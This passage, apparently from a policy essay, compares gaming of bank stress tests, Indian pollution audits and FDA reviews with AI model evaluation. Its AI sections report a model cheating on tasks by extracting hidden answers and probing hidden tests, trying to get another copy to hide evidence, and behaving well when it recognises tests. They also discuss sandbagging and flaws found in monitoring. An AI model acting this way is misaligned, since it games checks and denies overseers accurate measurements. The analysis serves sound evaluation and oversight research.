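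Such errors would not explain the market's reaction, because investors reacted before anyone had made the calculation. Some of the gaming is therefore probably real, but its size is less certain than the table suggests. In an earlier draft, Niepmann and Stebunovs estimated the average gain at 2.8% of capital rather than 1.7%.

Their allowance for risk has a different flaw, which may hide some gaming. They measure the riskiness of a bank's loans by its risk weights, the percentages that determine how much each asset counts in the capital ratio. Large banks often calculate these with internal models too. Niepmann and Stebunovs cite work by Behn and colleagues, who found that when Germany let banks do this, loans made under the new approach had lower risk weights than other loans but higher rates of default and loss. Plosser and Santos found that American banks short of capital understated the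 risk of syndicated loans, which several banks make together. If a bank understated its risk weights as well as its stress losses, some of the gaming would be counted as safer lending.

Philippon, Pessarossi and Camara (2017), in *Back-testing European stress tests*, checked the 2014 test against later events and reached a more favourable verdict. They devised the method that Niepmann and Stebunovs later borrowed. They estimated each bank's loss model from its projections, fed in what the economy actually did, and compared the predicted losses with the real ones. The projections were informative, and they found no bias by banks' size or ownership, or in the choice of scenarios. They did find signs that banks had understated their exposure in countries whose banking systems were weakest to begin with.

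Europe's economy was recovering after 2014, so this check tested the models in fairly normal conditions. A model can predict ordinary losses well and still fail in a crash, as did the model used in the stress test that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac passed.

Niepmann and Stebunovs also found that the 2016 models predicted actual losses from 2013 to 2016 about as well as the 2014 models, explaining 50% of the variation compared with 48%. Overall accuracy held up because models tended to improve at banks with thin capital buffers and get worse at stronger banks. Supervisors may have watched the weaker banks more closely.

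Whether banks have "substantially" gamed the tests therefore depends on the bank. The average bank gained little, and the models did not become less accurate overall. But the ten biggest gainers may have removed losses worth about a seventh of their capital, though the banks closest to trouble do not seem to have gamed the tests the most.

### Predicting the Federal Reserve

An American bank cannot adjust the Federal Reserve's model, but it can learn to predict the result. Niepmann and Stebunovs cite a 2015 study by Glasserman and Tangirala, who found that projected losses in the 2013 and 2014 tests were almost perfectly correlated for the banks that took part in both.

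Some of this has an innocent explanation. A bank that lent heavily on credit cards in 2013 probably still did so in 2014, and both years' scenarios described a severe recession. A test that ranked the same banks very differently each year might be a bad test, even though it would be harder to game.

Another study cited there, Gallardo and colleagues (2016), found that as results became more stable, sophisticated banks managed their capital above the regulatory minimum more aggressively. Shareholders seemed to approve of ambitious requests to pay out capital, even when the Federal Reserve at first rejected them. Holding less spare capital leaves a bank with less protection if the supervisor's model is wrong, though it isn't cheating. Barr expects publishing the models to shrink that margin further. However, Covas (2017) found that banks' own projections kept differing from the Federal Reserve's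 in ways that were only partly predictable, so banks had not fully worked out the Federal Reserve's methods.

The supervisor may also bias the results. According to Niepmann and Stebunovs, Bird and colleagues (2015) found that the Federal Reserve appeared to overstate projected capital ratios to support large banks and understate them to discipline poorly capitalised ones. Banks with inflated results were then less likely to raise capital or cut dividends. This resembles Shapiro and Zeng's theory, in which a strategic supervisor misreports a bank's condition to influence the bank's behaviour. But nobody can observe an unbiased projection, so measuring the bias requires estimating one first.

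### An experiment with pollution auditors

The bank studies compare institutions that differ in many ways. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives stronger evidence because it randomly assigned factories to different rules.

Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories with high potential to pollute to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure air and water pollution, and report to the factory and the state regulator. Formal safeguards barred an audit firm from working for the same plant more than three years in a row and let the regulator strike off auditors who filed false reports.

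Before the experiment, regulators, auditors and factory owners all said privately that the reports were unreliable. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper one cost about 40,000 rupees to carry out at a typical textile plant, so at least some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They randomly assigned 233 of the 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, to the new system and left the other 240 under the old one for comparison.

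Under the new system, a plant had to accept an auditor whom the researchers picked at random. The auditor received 45,000 rupees from a central pool instead of from the plant, whatever the audit found. The fee covered the cost of the measurements at an average plant and left a small profit.

Staff from engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the readings, in the same places and with the same methods, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew this could happen but not when. The colleges were never allowed to audit these plants, so they were not competing for the work.

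In the second year, auditors also earned more for accuracy, which the researchers judged by how closely the auditors' readings matched the repeat readings. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500. The average payment stayed at 45,000 rupees.

Near the end of that year, the colleges also took unannounced measurements at a sample of plants under the old rules. This let the researchers compare auditors' reports with independent measurements under both sets of rules.

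### Effects on reports and on pollution

The table gives the approximate share of readings within the legal limit, for all pollutants together.

| Plants | According to auditors | According to repeated measurements | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| New system | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

The new system removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance. Under the old system, reported readings clustered just below the limit. For particulates, the soot and dust from factory boilers, auditors placed 73% of readings between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself. Only 19% of the repeated measurements fell in that range, and 59% were over the limit. A reading just below the limit makes a plant look compliant without making it look suspiciously clean, and an auditor can write it down without measuring anything.

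Some false reporting survived. Under the new system, auditors still placed 39% of particulate readings in that range, against 14% of the repeated ones.

Factories knew when an auditor was coming but not when a college would check, so they could have run cleaner on audit days. An honest auditor would then have reported less pollution than the college found. But this would not explain why so many readings landed just below the limit or why auditors charged less than the measurements cost. Nor would it explain the difference between the two systems, because auditors arranged their visits in advance under both.

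By the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms were working under both systems at the same time. The same firm's reports were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants in the new system, where its income didn't depend on the plant, than at plants in the old one. The new system therefore did not simply attract more honest people.

The factories also polluted less. The researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups about six months after the last audits and found average levels 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, mostly because of cleaner waste water. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of this difference, which shrinks to 0.11 when the most extreme 1% of readings are capped.

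The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The improvement came from the dirtiest plants, probably because accurate reports exposed them to a much higher risk of punishment than plants just over the limit faced. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity in fewer than 10% of cases where its own inspectors found a plant slightly over the limit, but in over 70% of cases where they found pollution at more than ten times the limit.

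Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300, though these figures rest on strong assumptions. The experiment also lasted only two years, and auditors might have found ways to collude with the people who checked them if it had run longer.

### Which part of the reform worked

The plants in the new system got every part of the reform, so the experiment measures the effect of the whole package. The sample was too small to test each part separately. Other comparisons in the data give some evidence about the individual parts, but they do not rely on random assignment.

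The clearest of these is about the accuracy bonus. During the first year, auditors under the new system reported falling pollution, probably because the factories were getting cleaner. When the bonus began, reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old system. It is unlikely that actual pollution suddenly rose at just those plants. But auditors under the new system had already reported more pollution than those under the old one before the bonus began, so the other parts of the new system had some effect on their own.

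The evidence for the repeated measurements is weaker. Late in the experiment, when the colleges began checking plants under the old system, auditors who had recently been checked there reported more accurately at other plants in that system. Presumably they realised that someone might now check those reports too.

Higher pay alone probably had little effect. A firm that worked under both systems reported differently under each, even though its total income was the same whichever plant it was auditing. The new fee was about 21,000 rupees above the old average price, but an auditor who had previously measured nothing would have spent about 26,000 rupees more than before to do the job properly. Without checks, such an auditor could have kept the extra money and continued to invent numbers.

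The data do not separate the effects of random assignment and the central pool. Duflo and colleagues argue that each part of the reform depends on the others. If plants still chose their auditors, lenient auditors would still attract work. If a plant had to accept its assigned auditor but could negotiate the fee, it might pay too little for real measurements. If nobody checked the readings, a plant could bribe its assigned auditor. The argument is persuasive, and reformers who copy only one or two parts cannot expect the full result.

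Studies of credit rating agencies suggest that the problem extends beyond small audit firms in India. Duflo and colleagues cite Strobl and Xia (2011), who looked at companies rated by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the company-paid agency appeared to have more business at stake. Griffin and Tang (2011) found that, within one agency, the team that monitored complex securities judged them more accurately than the more commercially minded team that rated them.

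### Drugs approved close to a deadline

The best-known study of deadlines concerns the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Since 1992, drug companies have paid the agency fees under an arrangement in which it aims to finish its reviews on time. According to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008), a 1997 change shortened the target for standard reviews to ten months and kept the target for priority drugs at six.

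No law forces the FDA to meet its deadlines for drug reviews. But Congress considers the agency's record of meeting them when it renews its power to collect fees, which in 2008 paid for about half of a $680m budget for reviewing new drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001.

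Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) examined whether this speed led to more safety problems. The FDA approved 313 drugs between 1993 and 2004, 97 of them within two months of the deadline. KFF Health News reports that 14% of those 97 later had severe safety problems, compared with 3% of the other 216. Such problems included withdrawal from the market and a new "black box" warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label.

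KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* describes a 151-page memo in which Carpenter admitted leaving "four or five" black box warnings out of his data. He countered that the FDA had itself missed "a whole bunch" of them, and he put the raw data online. In the revised analysis, drugs approved near the deadline still did worse, but the rate of problems among the other drugs rose from 3% to 5%. The FDA had not yet reviewed the new figures when the news report appeared.

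A handful of warnings could matter this much because so few drugs received one. Three per cent of the 216 drugs in the original comparison group is six or seven, and 5% of the 226 in the revised group is about 11. If the rate near the deadline had stayed at 14%, the correction alone would have cut the ratio between the groups from nearly five to less than three.

Reviewers also probably take longer over drugs with worrying or confusing evidence, and a larger sample would not remove this difficulty. Suppose haste does no harm, but 12% of difficult drugs and 2% of easy ones later cause serious problems. If 80% of the drugs approved near the deadline are difficult, compared with 10% of those approved at other times, the rates of later problems will be 10% and 3%. This resembles the published result, even though the deadline causes no mistakes in this example.

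The researchers could partly address this because they also had approval times for all new types of drug molecule that the FDA reviewed between 1950 and 2004, so they could compare the timing of approvals before and after the deadlines took effect. If approvals began to bunch just before the new deadlines, the deadlines were affecting when reviewers decided. The bunching wouldn't show whether reviewers decided badly or just stopped postponing decisions they were ready to make.

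Carpenter and colleagues, quoted in Psychiatric Times, recommend "relying more on staffing and less on deadlines", which they expect would keep reviews equally efficient without the added risk. Someone who doubts their estimate could still accept that advice if the extra staff cost less than the harm they prevented.

### What carries over to AI evaluators

The finding most likely to apply to AI is that an auditor's report depends on who can take away the auditor's work. AI evaluators often depend on developers for both fees and access to models. Paying evaluators from a central pool would end their dependence on developers for fees, but a developer could still punish a harsh evaluator by giving it less time with the next model or a more limited version of it. The nearest equivalent to the Gujarat reform would combine the pool with an outside body that assigns evaluators and a rule that developers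 must give them full access.

Random assignment would also be harder for AI, because only a few organisations may be able to test whether a model helps people make biological weapons. Gujarat had 34 to 42 audit firms to take a standard set of measurements. Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors who need a long time to learn a client's affairs should stay with the same client for more than a year. That probably suits AI, because an evaluator needs time to learn a developer's tools and safeguards.

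Having few evaluators might help in one respect, since each has a reputation to protect. Duflo and colleagues accept that auditors in a concentrated market have better incentives, but add that recent American experience shows this isn't enough without oversight. An evaluator with only five possible clients would also risk losing a large share of its business if it offended one.

Repeated measurements could work better for AI than for pollution in one way. A factory's emissions change from day to day, but a developer can store the exact version of a model that the evaluators tested, along with its filters and settings. A second team could rerun the evaluation months later, but it would need the developer's help if the developer had replaced the model or ended the evaluators' access. Requiring developers to keep the tested version and make it available for checks would cost little compared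 with training a new model.

Spot checks are less effective for AI models because there are few evaluations to check. If checkers repeat 20% of an auditor's readings and always recognise a false one, an auditor who falsifies 30 readings has about a 0.1% chance of escaping detection. Under the same conditions, an evaluator who slants four reports on AI models has a 41% chance (0.8⁴). The checkers would therefore have to repeat most AI evaluations, or at least all those that support a major release.

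An accuracy bonus would be harder to copy. The engineering colleges could measure pollution with standard equipment, whereas two competent teams may get different scores from the same model because one is better at elicitation. If a second team gets the model to do something dangerous that the first could not, the first team missed it, but a lower score from the second team may only mean that it did a worse job. A bonus for finding abilities that other testers missed would therefore make more sense than one for agreeing with them.

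Niepmann and Stebunovs's comparison could be applied to AI models with little change. When a developer replaces its tests, an outsider could run the old and new tests on both the old and new models. If each model looks safest on the tests used for its release, the developer may have chosen tests to suit the model. There could be an honest reason, such as old questions leaking into the training data, but the developer would need to explain the result. Outsiders would need the old tests and models to make this comparison, much as the bank researchers needed detailed loss figures.

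The drug study's findings are the least certain to apply to AI testing. FDA reviewers had months for each drug, while some AI testers have reported having only days. A shorter period seems more likely to cause mistakes, but the study doesn't show how many more. It does suggest that independence from the company doesn't protect reviewers from time pressure, since the FDA's reviewers worked for the government. To repeat the study for AI, researchers would need to know when testers finished, how close that was to the launch and which models later caused harm. There have been far fewer than 313 major releases, and there are few known harms.

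The results from the Gujarat factories also suggest a limit to what better testing can achieve. More accurate reports mainly changed the behaviour of plants that expected severe punishment. Under the voluntary American arrangements, a developer that receives a bad report from an honest evaluator may be embarrassed and lose some customers, but it can still release the model.

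## Whether a model's test score shows what it can do

Even testers with enough time and no stake in the result can clear a dangerous model, because its score depends on how they set up the test. A bank's projected losses similarly depend on the recession its supervisor assumes. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac kept passing their stress test partly because it assumed too mild a fall in house prices.

AI testers choose the tasks, the tools the model may use, how many attempts it gets and how long they spend testing it. A poor choice usually makes the model look weaker, and therefore safer, than it is. The main exception is when the model saw the answers in training or finds them during the test. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, argues that a claim about a model's abilities that omits these details "is really just a claim about a testing configuration".

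### Tasks, tools, attempts and time

A test's tasks may leave out the part of an attack where the model would help most. According to *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, by the research institute Epoch AI, fixed questions marked automatically made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests for biological risk, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Epoch AI considers these the only tests in use whose published results outsiders can clearly interpret, because developers disclose too little about the others. But a written question may not show whether a model could help an amateur fix a failed experiment.

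Testing a model without tools can hide an ability completely. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, has observed that models often fail a task with no tools and then succeed with a better set-up (cited in *Frontier Lag*). A developer could truthfully report that a model failed a task, and a week later a customer could get it to succeed by connecting it to a search engine and a programming environment.

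The number of attempts a test allows matters because attackers can try more than once. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 5% of attempts. A tester who allows one attempt will usually record a failure, but an attacker who makes 20 independent attempts, and can tell when one has worked, has a 64% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95²⁰).

Short testing periods leave less time to find out what a model can do. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reported in 2025 that METR had less time to test o3 than it had for an earlier OpenAI model. METR expected more elicitation to produce higher scores.

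OpenAI accepts much of this argument in its Preparedness Framework. In a passage quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), it commits to testing dangerous capabilities at the most capable settings, with the best available supporting software and a version of the model that rarely refuses. Even then, it treats the result of any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". If the developer's best effort gives only a lower bound, a score just under a capability threshold is a poor basis for concluding that the model can't reach it.

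When OpenAI updated its GPT-5.6 models in August 2026, it tested how they behave towards users, including on forbidden content and mental health, at the lowest reasoning settings, because most use happens there. This is a sensible way to estimate what an ordinary user will see, but good results at those settings don't show whether the models also refuse harmful requests at the other settings, which an attacker can choose.

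*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* concludes that most evaluations of AI risk tend to underestimate the worst case. It lists ways to reduce the error: giving the model tools, removing its refusals, and making small changes to its weights and activations to see how it behaves. All of them take extra work and would probably make the developer's model look more dangerous.

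### Results with and without safeguards

A test of the finished product measures the model and its safeguards together. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, by Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI (2025), argues that developers should publish results both with and without safeguards. Results without them show what an attacker would gain from stolen weights or a successful jailbreak, and results with them show whether the safeguards work. The paper found that most companies reported only one of the two. Google reported results for Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards, while Anthropic reported results for Claude 3 and 3.5 only from versions that seldom refused.

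They demonstrated the idea on four models, all now old. They first asked each model chemistry questions that are relevant to weapons but harmless enough not to set off its filters. Then they rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make, and counted how often the model complied.

The last column of the table shows a rough calculation that uses a method from *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), which multiplies a model's knowledge by its willingness to answer.

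| Model | Correct answers to chemistry questions | Dangerous requests it complied with | Knowledge × willingness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% | 35–38% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Under 15% | At most 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Under 15% | At most 8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Under 15% | At most 7% |

With their safeguards working, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro look about equally safe. If the safeguards failed completely, o1's score would rise to between 70% and 75% and Gemini's to 45%. Readers would miss this difference if a developer published only refusal rates. Chemistry scores alone would not be enough either, because GPT-4o scored about the same as o1 but complied far more often.

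Bowen and colleagues had no access to versions without safeguards, so they used the harmless questions as a substitute. They stress that this was a demonstration rather than a safety evaluation. The multiplication may also exaggerate the danger, as *The Safety Gap Toolkit* acknowledges, because a model may be worse at answering dangerous questions than harmless ones. The toolkit's case study covered two families of open-weight models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. In both, the gap between what a model would do with and without safeguards was wider for larger models. If other families follow the same pattern, a developer that publishes only results with safeguards leaves out more as its models get larger.

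Safeguards can also stop covering something without anyone noticing. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a personal blog post on ai.rud.is, notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers and then retroactively rated the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons less favourably. Anyone who relied on the safeguards during those months would have needed the figure for the model alone.

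### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's flagship model, shows how much one scoring decision can change a result. METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. It uses more than 100 programming tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

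In June 2026, METR (2026) detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. Cheating here means exploiting a bug in the test or using a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others, it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal what the hidden tests would check.

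METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

| How METR counted runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | – |

An invented example shows why the figures differ so much. In ten runs at a long task, a model succeeds without cheating in three, fails without cheating in three and cheats in four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the tester discards those runs and 70% if cheating counts as success. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate falls to 50%, so this task could be longer than the model's horizon, equal to it or shorter than it, depending on how the tester treats cheating.

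METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. The 11.3-hour figure counts cheating as failure and may be too low, because the model might have been able to do those tasks honestly. The 270-hour figure counts cheating as success and may be far too high, because stealing an answer takes a different skill from the one the task was meant to measure. Discarding the runs left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks, and the upper end of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work. The two higher estimates also lie well beyond the longest tasks in the set, so they depend on extending a curve past the data.

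METR nevertheless concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI that improves itself. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. These suggested that Sol was not significantly better than the best existing models at software and research tasks.

This is a reasonable inference about a model that is one step in a series, but it can't identify a model that breaks the trend, which is the case that matters most. It also relies on scores supplied by the company under test. METR's conclusion covers less than OpenAI's own. In its system card for the GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI judged that none of them had reached High for self-improvement, the lower of its two thresholds, while METR concluded in its post only that Sol was below Critical.

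OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says the staff were checking for confidential information and that it did not change any conclusions because of their review. It also warns that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, and that readers should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

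### Small samples and second tries

A dangerous model can look safe by luck, even when the tasks are well chosen and the model doesn't cheat. A model that succeeds at a task with probability *p* has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of failing *n* independent attempts in a row. Ten straight failures rule out only success rates above about 26% at 95% confidence, because 0.74¹⁰ is about 5%. Fifty straight failures rule out rates above about 6%, and it takes about 300 to rule out rates above 1%.

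| Attempts, all failures | Highest success rate compatible with the result | Chance that an attacker with that rate succeeds within 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Over 99% |
| 50 | 6% | 70% |
| 300 | 1% | 18% |

Seeing no successes in ten attempts therefore rules out very little if attackers can try as often as they like. The table shows the worst case that fits the data, and the true rate may be zero. But if a developer reports "no successes" without the number of attempts, readers can't tell these possibilities apart. Running a full simulation with novices 300 times would be extremely expensive. A developer can run a computer task 300 times in a few days, so it has less excuse for a small sample on those tasks.

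Testing again after a fail creates the opposite problem. Suppose a test wrongly passes a dangerous model 10% of the time, and the developer runs it five times, independently, and reports the best result. The chance of at least one false pass is

1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%.

This can happen without dishonesty if a team reruns only the tests with alarming scores, the habit that Parlatore and Philippon worried about among bank staff. Real repetitions are seldom fully independent, since the same model tends to fail the same tasks, so the true figure would usually lie between 10% and 41%.

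The developer could instead require a pass on all five runs. If the runs were independent, a dangerous model with a 10% chance of passing each one would pass all five about once in 100,000 attempts, but a safe model with a 95% chance of passing each one would pass all five only 77% of the time. This reasoning doesn't apply if the developer has really changed the model between tests, because the old score describes a different model.

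### When a model recognises the test

More attempts don't help if the model behaves well because it has worked out that it is being tested. METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, which reasoned about its evaluation environment. METR did not report how often this happened. A rate based on what a model writes would be a minimum, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

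Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that the organisation's work with OpenAI showed that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behaviour. The same collaboration found that, as reinforcement learning continues, models can increasingly favour what they think a grader wants over what the user asked for. Training that rewards high scores could therefore produce models that look for signs of a grader.

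How much a favourable result shows about a model depends on how often the model recognised the tests. For example, a hypothetical model misbehaves in 10 of 1,000 test runs, or 1%, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises half of the runs as tests, all ten cases come from the other 500, so it misbehaves 2% of the time when it doesn't recognise a test. If it recognises 95% of them, the ten cases come from only 50 runs, and that rate is 20%. A tester who doesn't know how often the model recognises tests can't tell which rate is right, and the problem grows as models get better at recognising them.

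This affects tests of conduct most directly, as in the case of GPT-6.1 Astra, because a model can pass them by behaving well only for as long as the test lasts. It could also affect a capability evaluation if a model did badly on purpose. In its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), METR judged that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming deliberately, but expected to need considerable work to keep making such judgements about stronger models.

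Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly, and OpenAI caught this through its monitoring and told METR. One of the incidents OpenAI shared involved attempts to instruct another copy of the model to hide evidence. METR found it reassuring that these faults were visible and that OpenAI disclosed them, since a company that notices them would probably notice worse ones. If a future model shows far fewer faults, METR may become more worried, because the model may have learned to evade detection.

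The argument is sound, but it means that no test result on conduct is clearly good news for a developer. Visible misbehaviour is a reason to hold a model back, and its absence could mean that the model behaves better or that it is better at hiding misbehaviour. METR says testers can't determine which is true with a traditional pre-release evaluation, because they would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

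### When the tests become too easy

A test can rule out a dangerous ability only while models fail it. Developers often choose tasks that are easier than causing the harm they fear, so that failure is reassuring. For example, a model that can't complete a small research project surely can't run a laboratory. But a model that passes may be just good enough for the small project or capable of much more, and its score would be the same either way.

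Anthropic reached this point with its tests for automated AI research. It still rated the risk as "low" in its second Risk Report in August 2026, but according to ai.rud.is, it was less confident because its best task-based tests had become too easy. When this happens, developers can treat the model as though it had crossed the threshold, as Anthropic and OpenAI did for weapons and cyberattacks, or build harder tests, which is slow. Anthropic has also used two kinds of evidence that take less work to gather: comparison with an older model and the opinions of its staff.

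Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, compares the model with an older one, Fable 5, which Anthropic had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk. Anthropic reasons that Opus 5 is no more capable overall than Fable 5 and shows no new worrying properties. In any such comparison, a mistake about the older model carries over to the new one.

Anthropic surveyed employees who had used Claude Opus 4.6 in their own work. Such a survey has some advantages over a set of test tasks, because researchers who have spent weeks with a model know where it gets stuck and have seen it attempt real projects rather than ones chosen because they are easy to mark. Anthropic cited the survey in its February 2026 Risk Report as evidence that the model, and any less capable Anthropic model, posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research.

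METR (2026) reviewed that part of the report in May and found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and the questions were poorly framed. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative one. METR added that the report did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could automate all of it.

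One mistaken "no" might matter in a survey this small, though it hardly would among a thousand people, particularly if the person who didn't answer was the one who had pushed the model hardest. The employees also had reasons to favor one answer. Many own shares in the company, and some may not want to believe that a machine could replace them, though others have reason to exaggerate what they built.

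METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had only the report's evidence. It agreed because its own evaluations since Opus 4.6's release supported the conclusion, as did the absence of any public report of the model automating a major field of research. Part of that evidence existed only because Anthropic had already released the model, so a company can't use evidence of that kind to decide whether to launch.

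### Hidden tasks, repeated tests and safety margins

Keeping tasks unpublished stops a developer from training its model on them, but the model may still find the answers during the test. METR hid the answers and final checks from Sol, but the model searched for them and sometimes found them. Testers therefore also have to secure the answers and checks against the model during the test, which is partly a computer security problem.

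The evidence for having a second team check the work is better. METR found the miscounted answer and the weak reasoning in Anthropic's report by examining material Anthropic already had, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version in line with its comments. In March, METR (2026) had expected similar revisions after reviewing a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage. The European Central Bank checked banks' records in much the same way in 2014. Rereading evidence takes far less work than repeating an evaluation, but it can't reveal an ability that the first team never elicited. METR's evaluation of Sol was only partly independent, because METR needed OpenAI's scores to reach a conclusion.

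A safety margin can make a decision less sensitive to disputed measurements. Say a developer thinks a model becomes dangerous at a time horizon of 40 hours. If it acts only at that figure, Sol passes on the 11.3-hour estimate and fails on the 71-hour and 270-hour estimates, so the decision depends entirely on how the testers count cheating. If the developer adds safeguards at 10 hours, a quarter of the dangerous level, all three estimates would trigger them, but so would some safe models. When Anthropic and OpenAI treated models as dangerous because they couldn't rule it out, they were applying such a margin without giving it a number. Developers have no past disasters from which to calculate the right size, and Sol's highest estimate was about 24 times its lowest.

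Fixing the criteria beforehand helps prevent evaluators from picking the result they prefer. METR already had a standard rule that cheating counts as failure, so it could not be accused of choosing 11.3 hours because it liked the answer. But the rule didn't make the figure right, and METR was correct to distrust it when so many runs involved cheating. A better plan would also state what happens when the measurement is unreliable. For instance, if some scoring methods put the model above the threshold and others put it below, the developer would treat the model as having crossed it. The plan would also limit the number of retests and require the developer to report all of them.

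None of these remedies works well for a model that recognises the test. To assess such a model, outsiders need to see how it behaves in ordinary work inside the company.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research agrees with METR that a model can do harm before its release, and gives two more reasons why testing the finished model is not enough: many risks depend on the company's own procedures and monitoring, and models may recognise when they are being tested. Apollo says that a test of the final version could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development.

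Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September 2026 to bring in embedded evaluators. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access. OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers four organisations, including METR and Apollo. The terms differ considerably.

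| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Internal tools on a par with those of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers |
| Conversations with staff | As with a colleague, except about customer data, legally privileged matters and model architecture | Freely with approved employees; with others, only after involving OpenAI |
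| Publication | Without Anthropic's approval | Two reports; nothing from staff conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| Redactions | Only in narrow categories set beforehand; METR may say whether they were justified | Confidential information, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable; Apollo may explain their effect |

Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) and CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* describe METR's terms in detail. METR is the only evaluator in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrower reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

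OpenAI's other arrangements are narrower still. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and, under a preliminary agreement, its monitoring. The fourth organisation, Goodfire, will analyse models' internals during training, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

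Critics say this falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four evaluators seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). She values those conversations because employees can tell evaluators what they are missing. OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, welcomes the choice of organisations and the work they will do, but agrees that they do not have employee-like access.

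The restriction on conversations matters because outsiders can learn of some concerns only by talking to employees. The testers who had doubts about the GPT-4o update in 2025, for example, had no score to support them. Under Apollo's terms, an unapproved employee with a similar worry could not have a substantive conversation with the evaluators without OpenAI's knowledge.

Two earlier exercises provide the best evidence that inside access helps evaluators find flaws. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal AI agents, and METR reported in March 2026 that the attacks had uncovered several new vulnerabilities. In October it reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had also spent three weeks doing this at OpenAI and had found a number of vulnerabilities. Nobody could have found these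 flaws by testing a finished model from outside. But the flaws are in the companies' monitoring, so they don't yet show that an embedded evaluator would give a model a different score.

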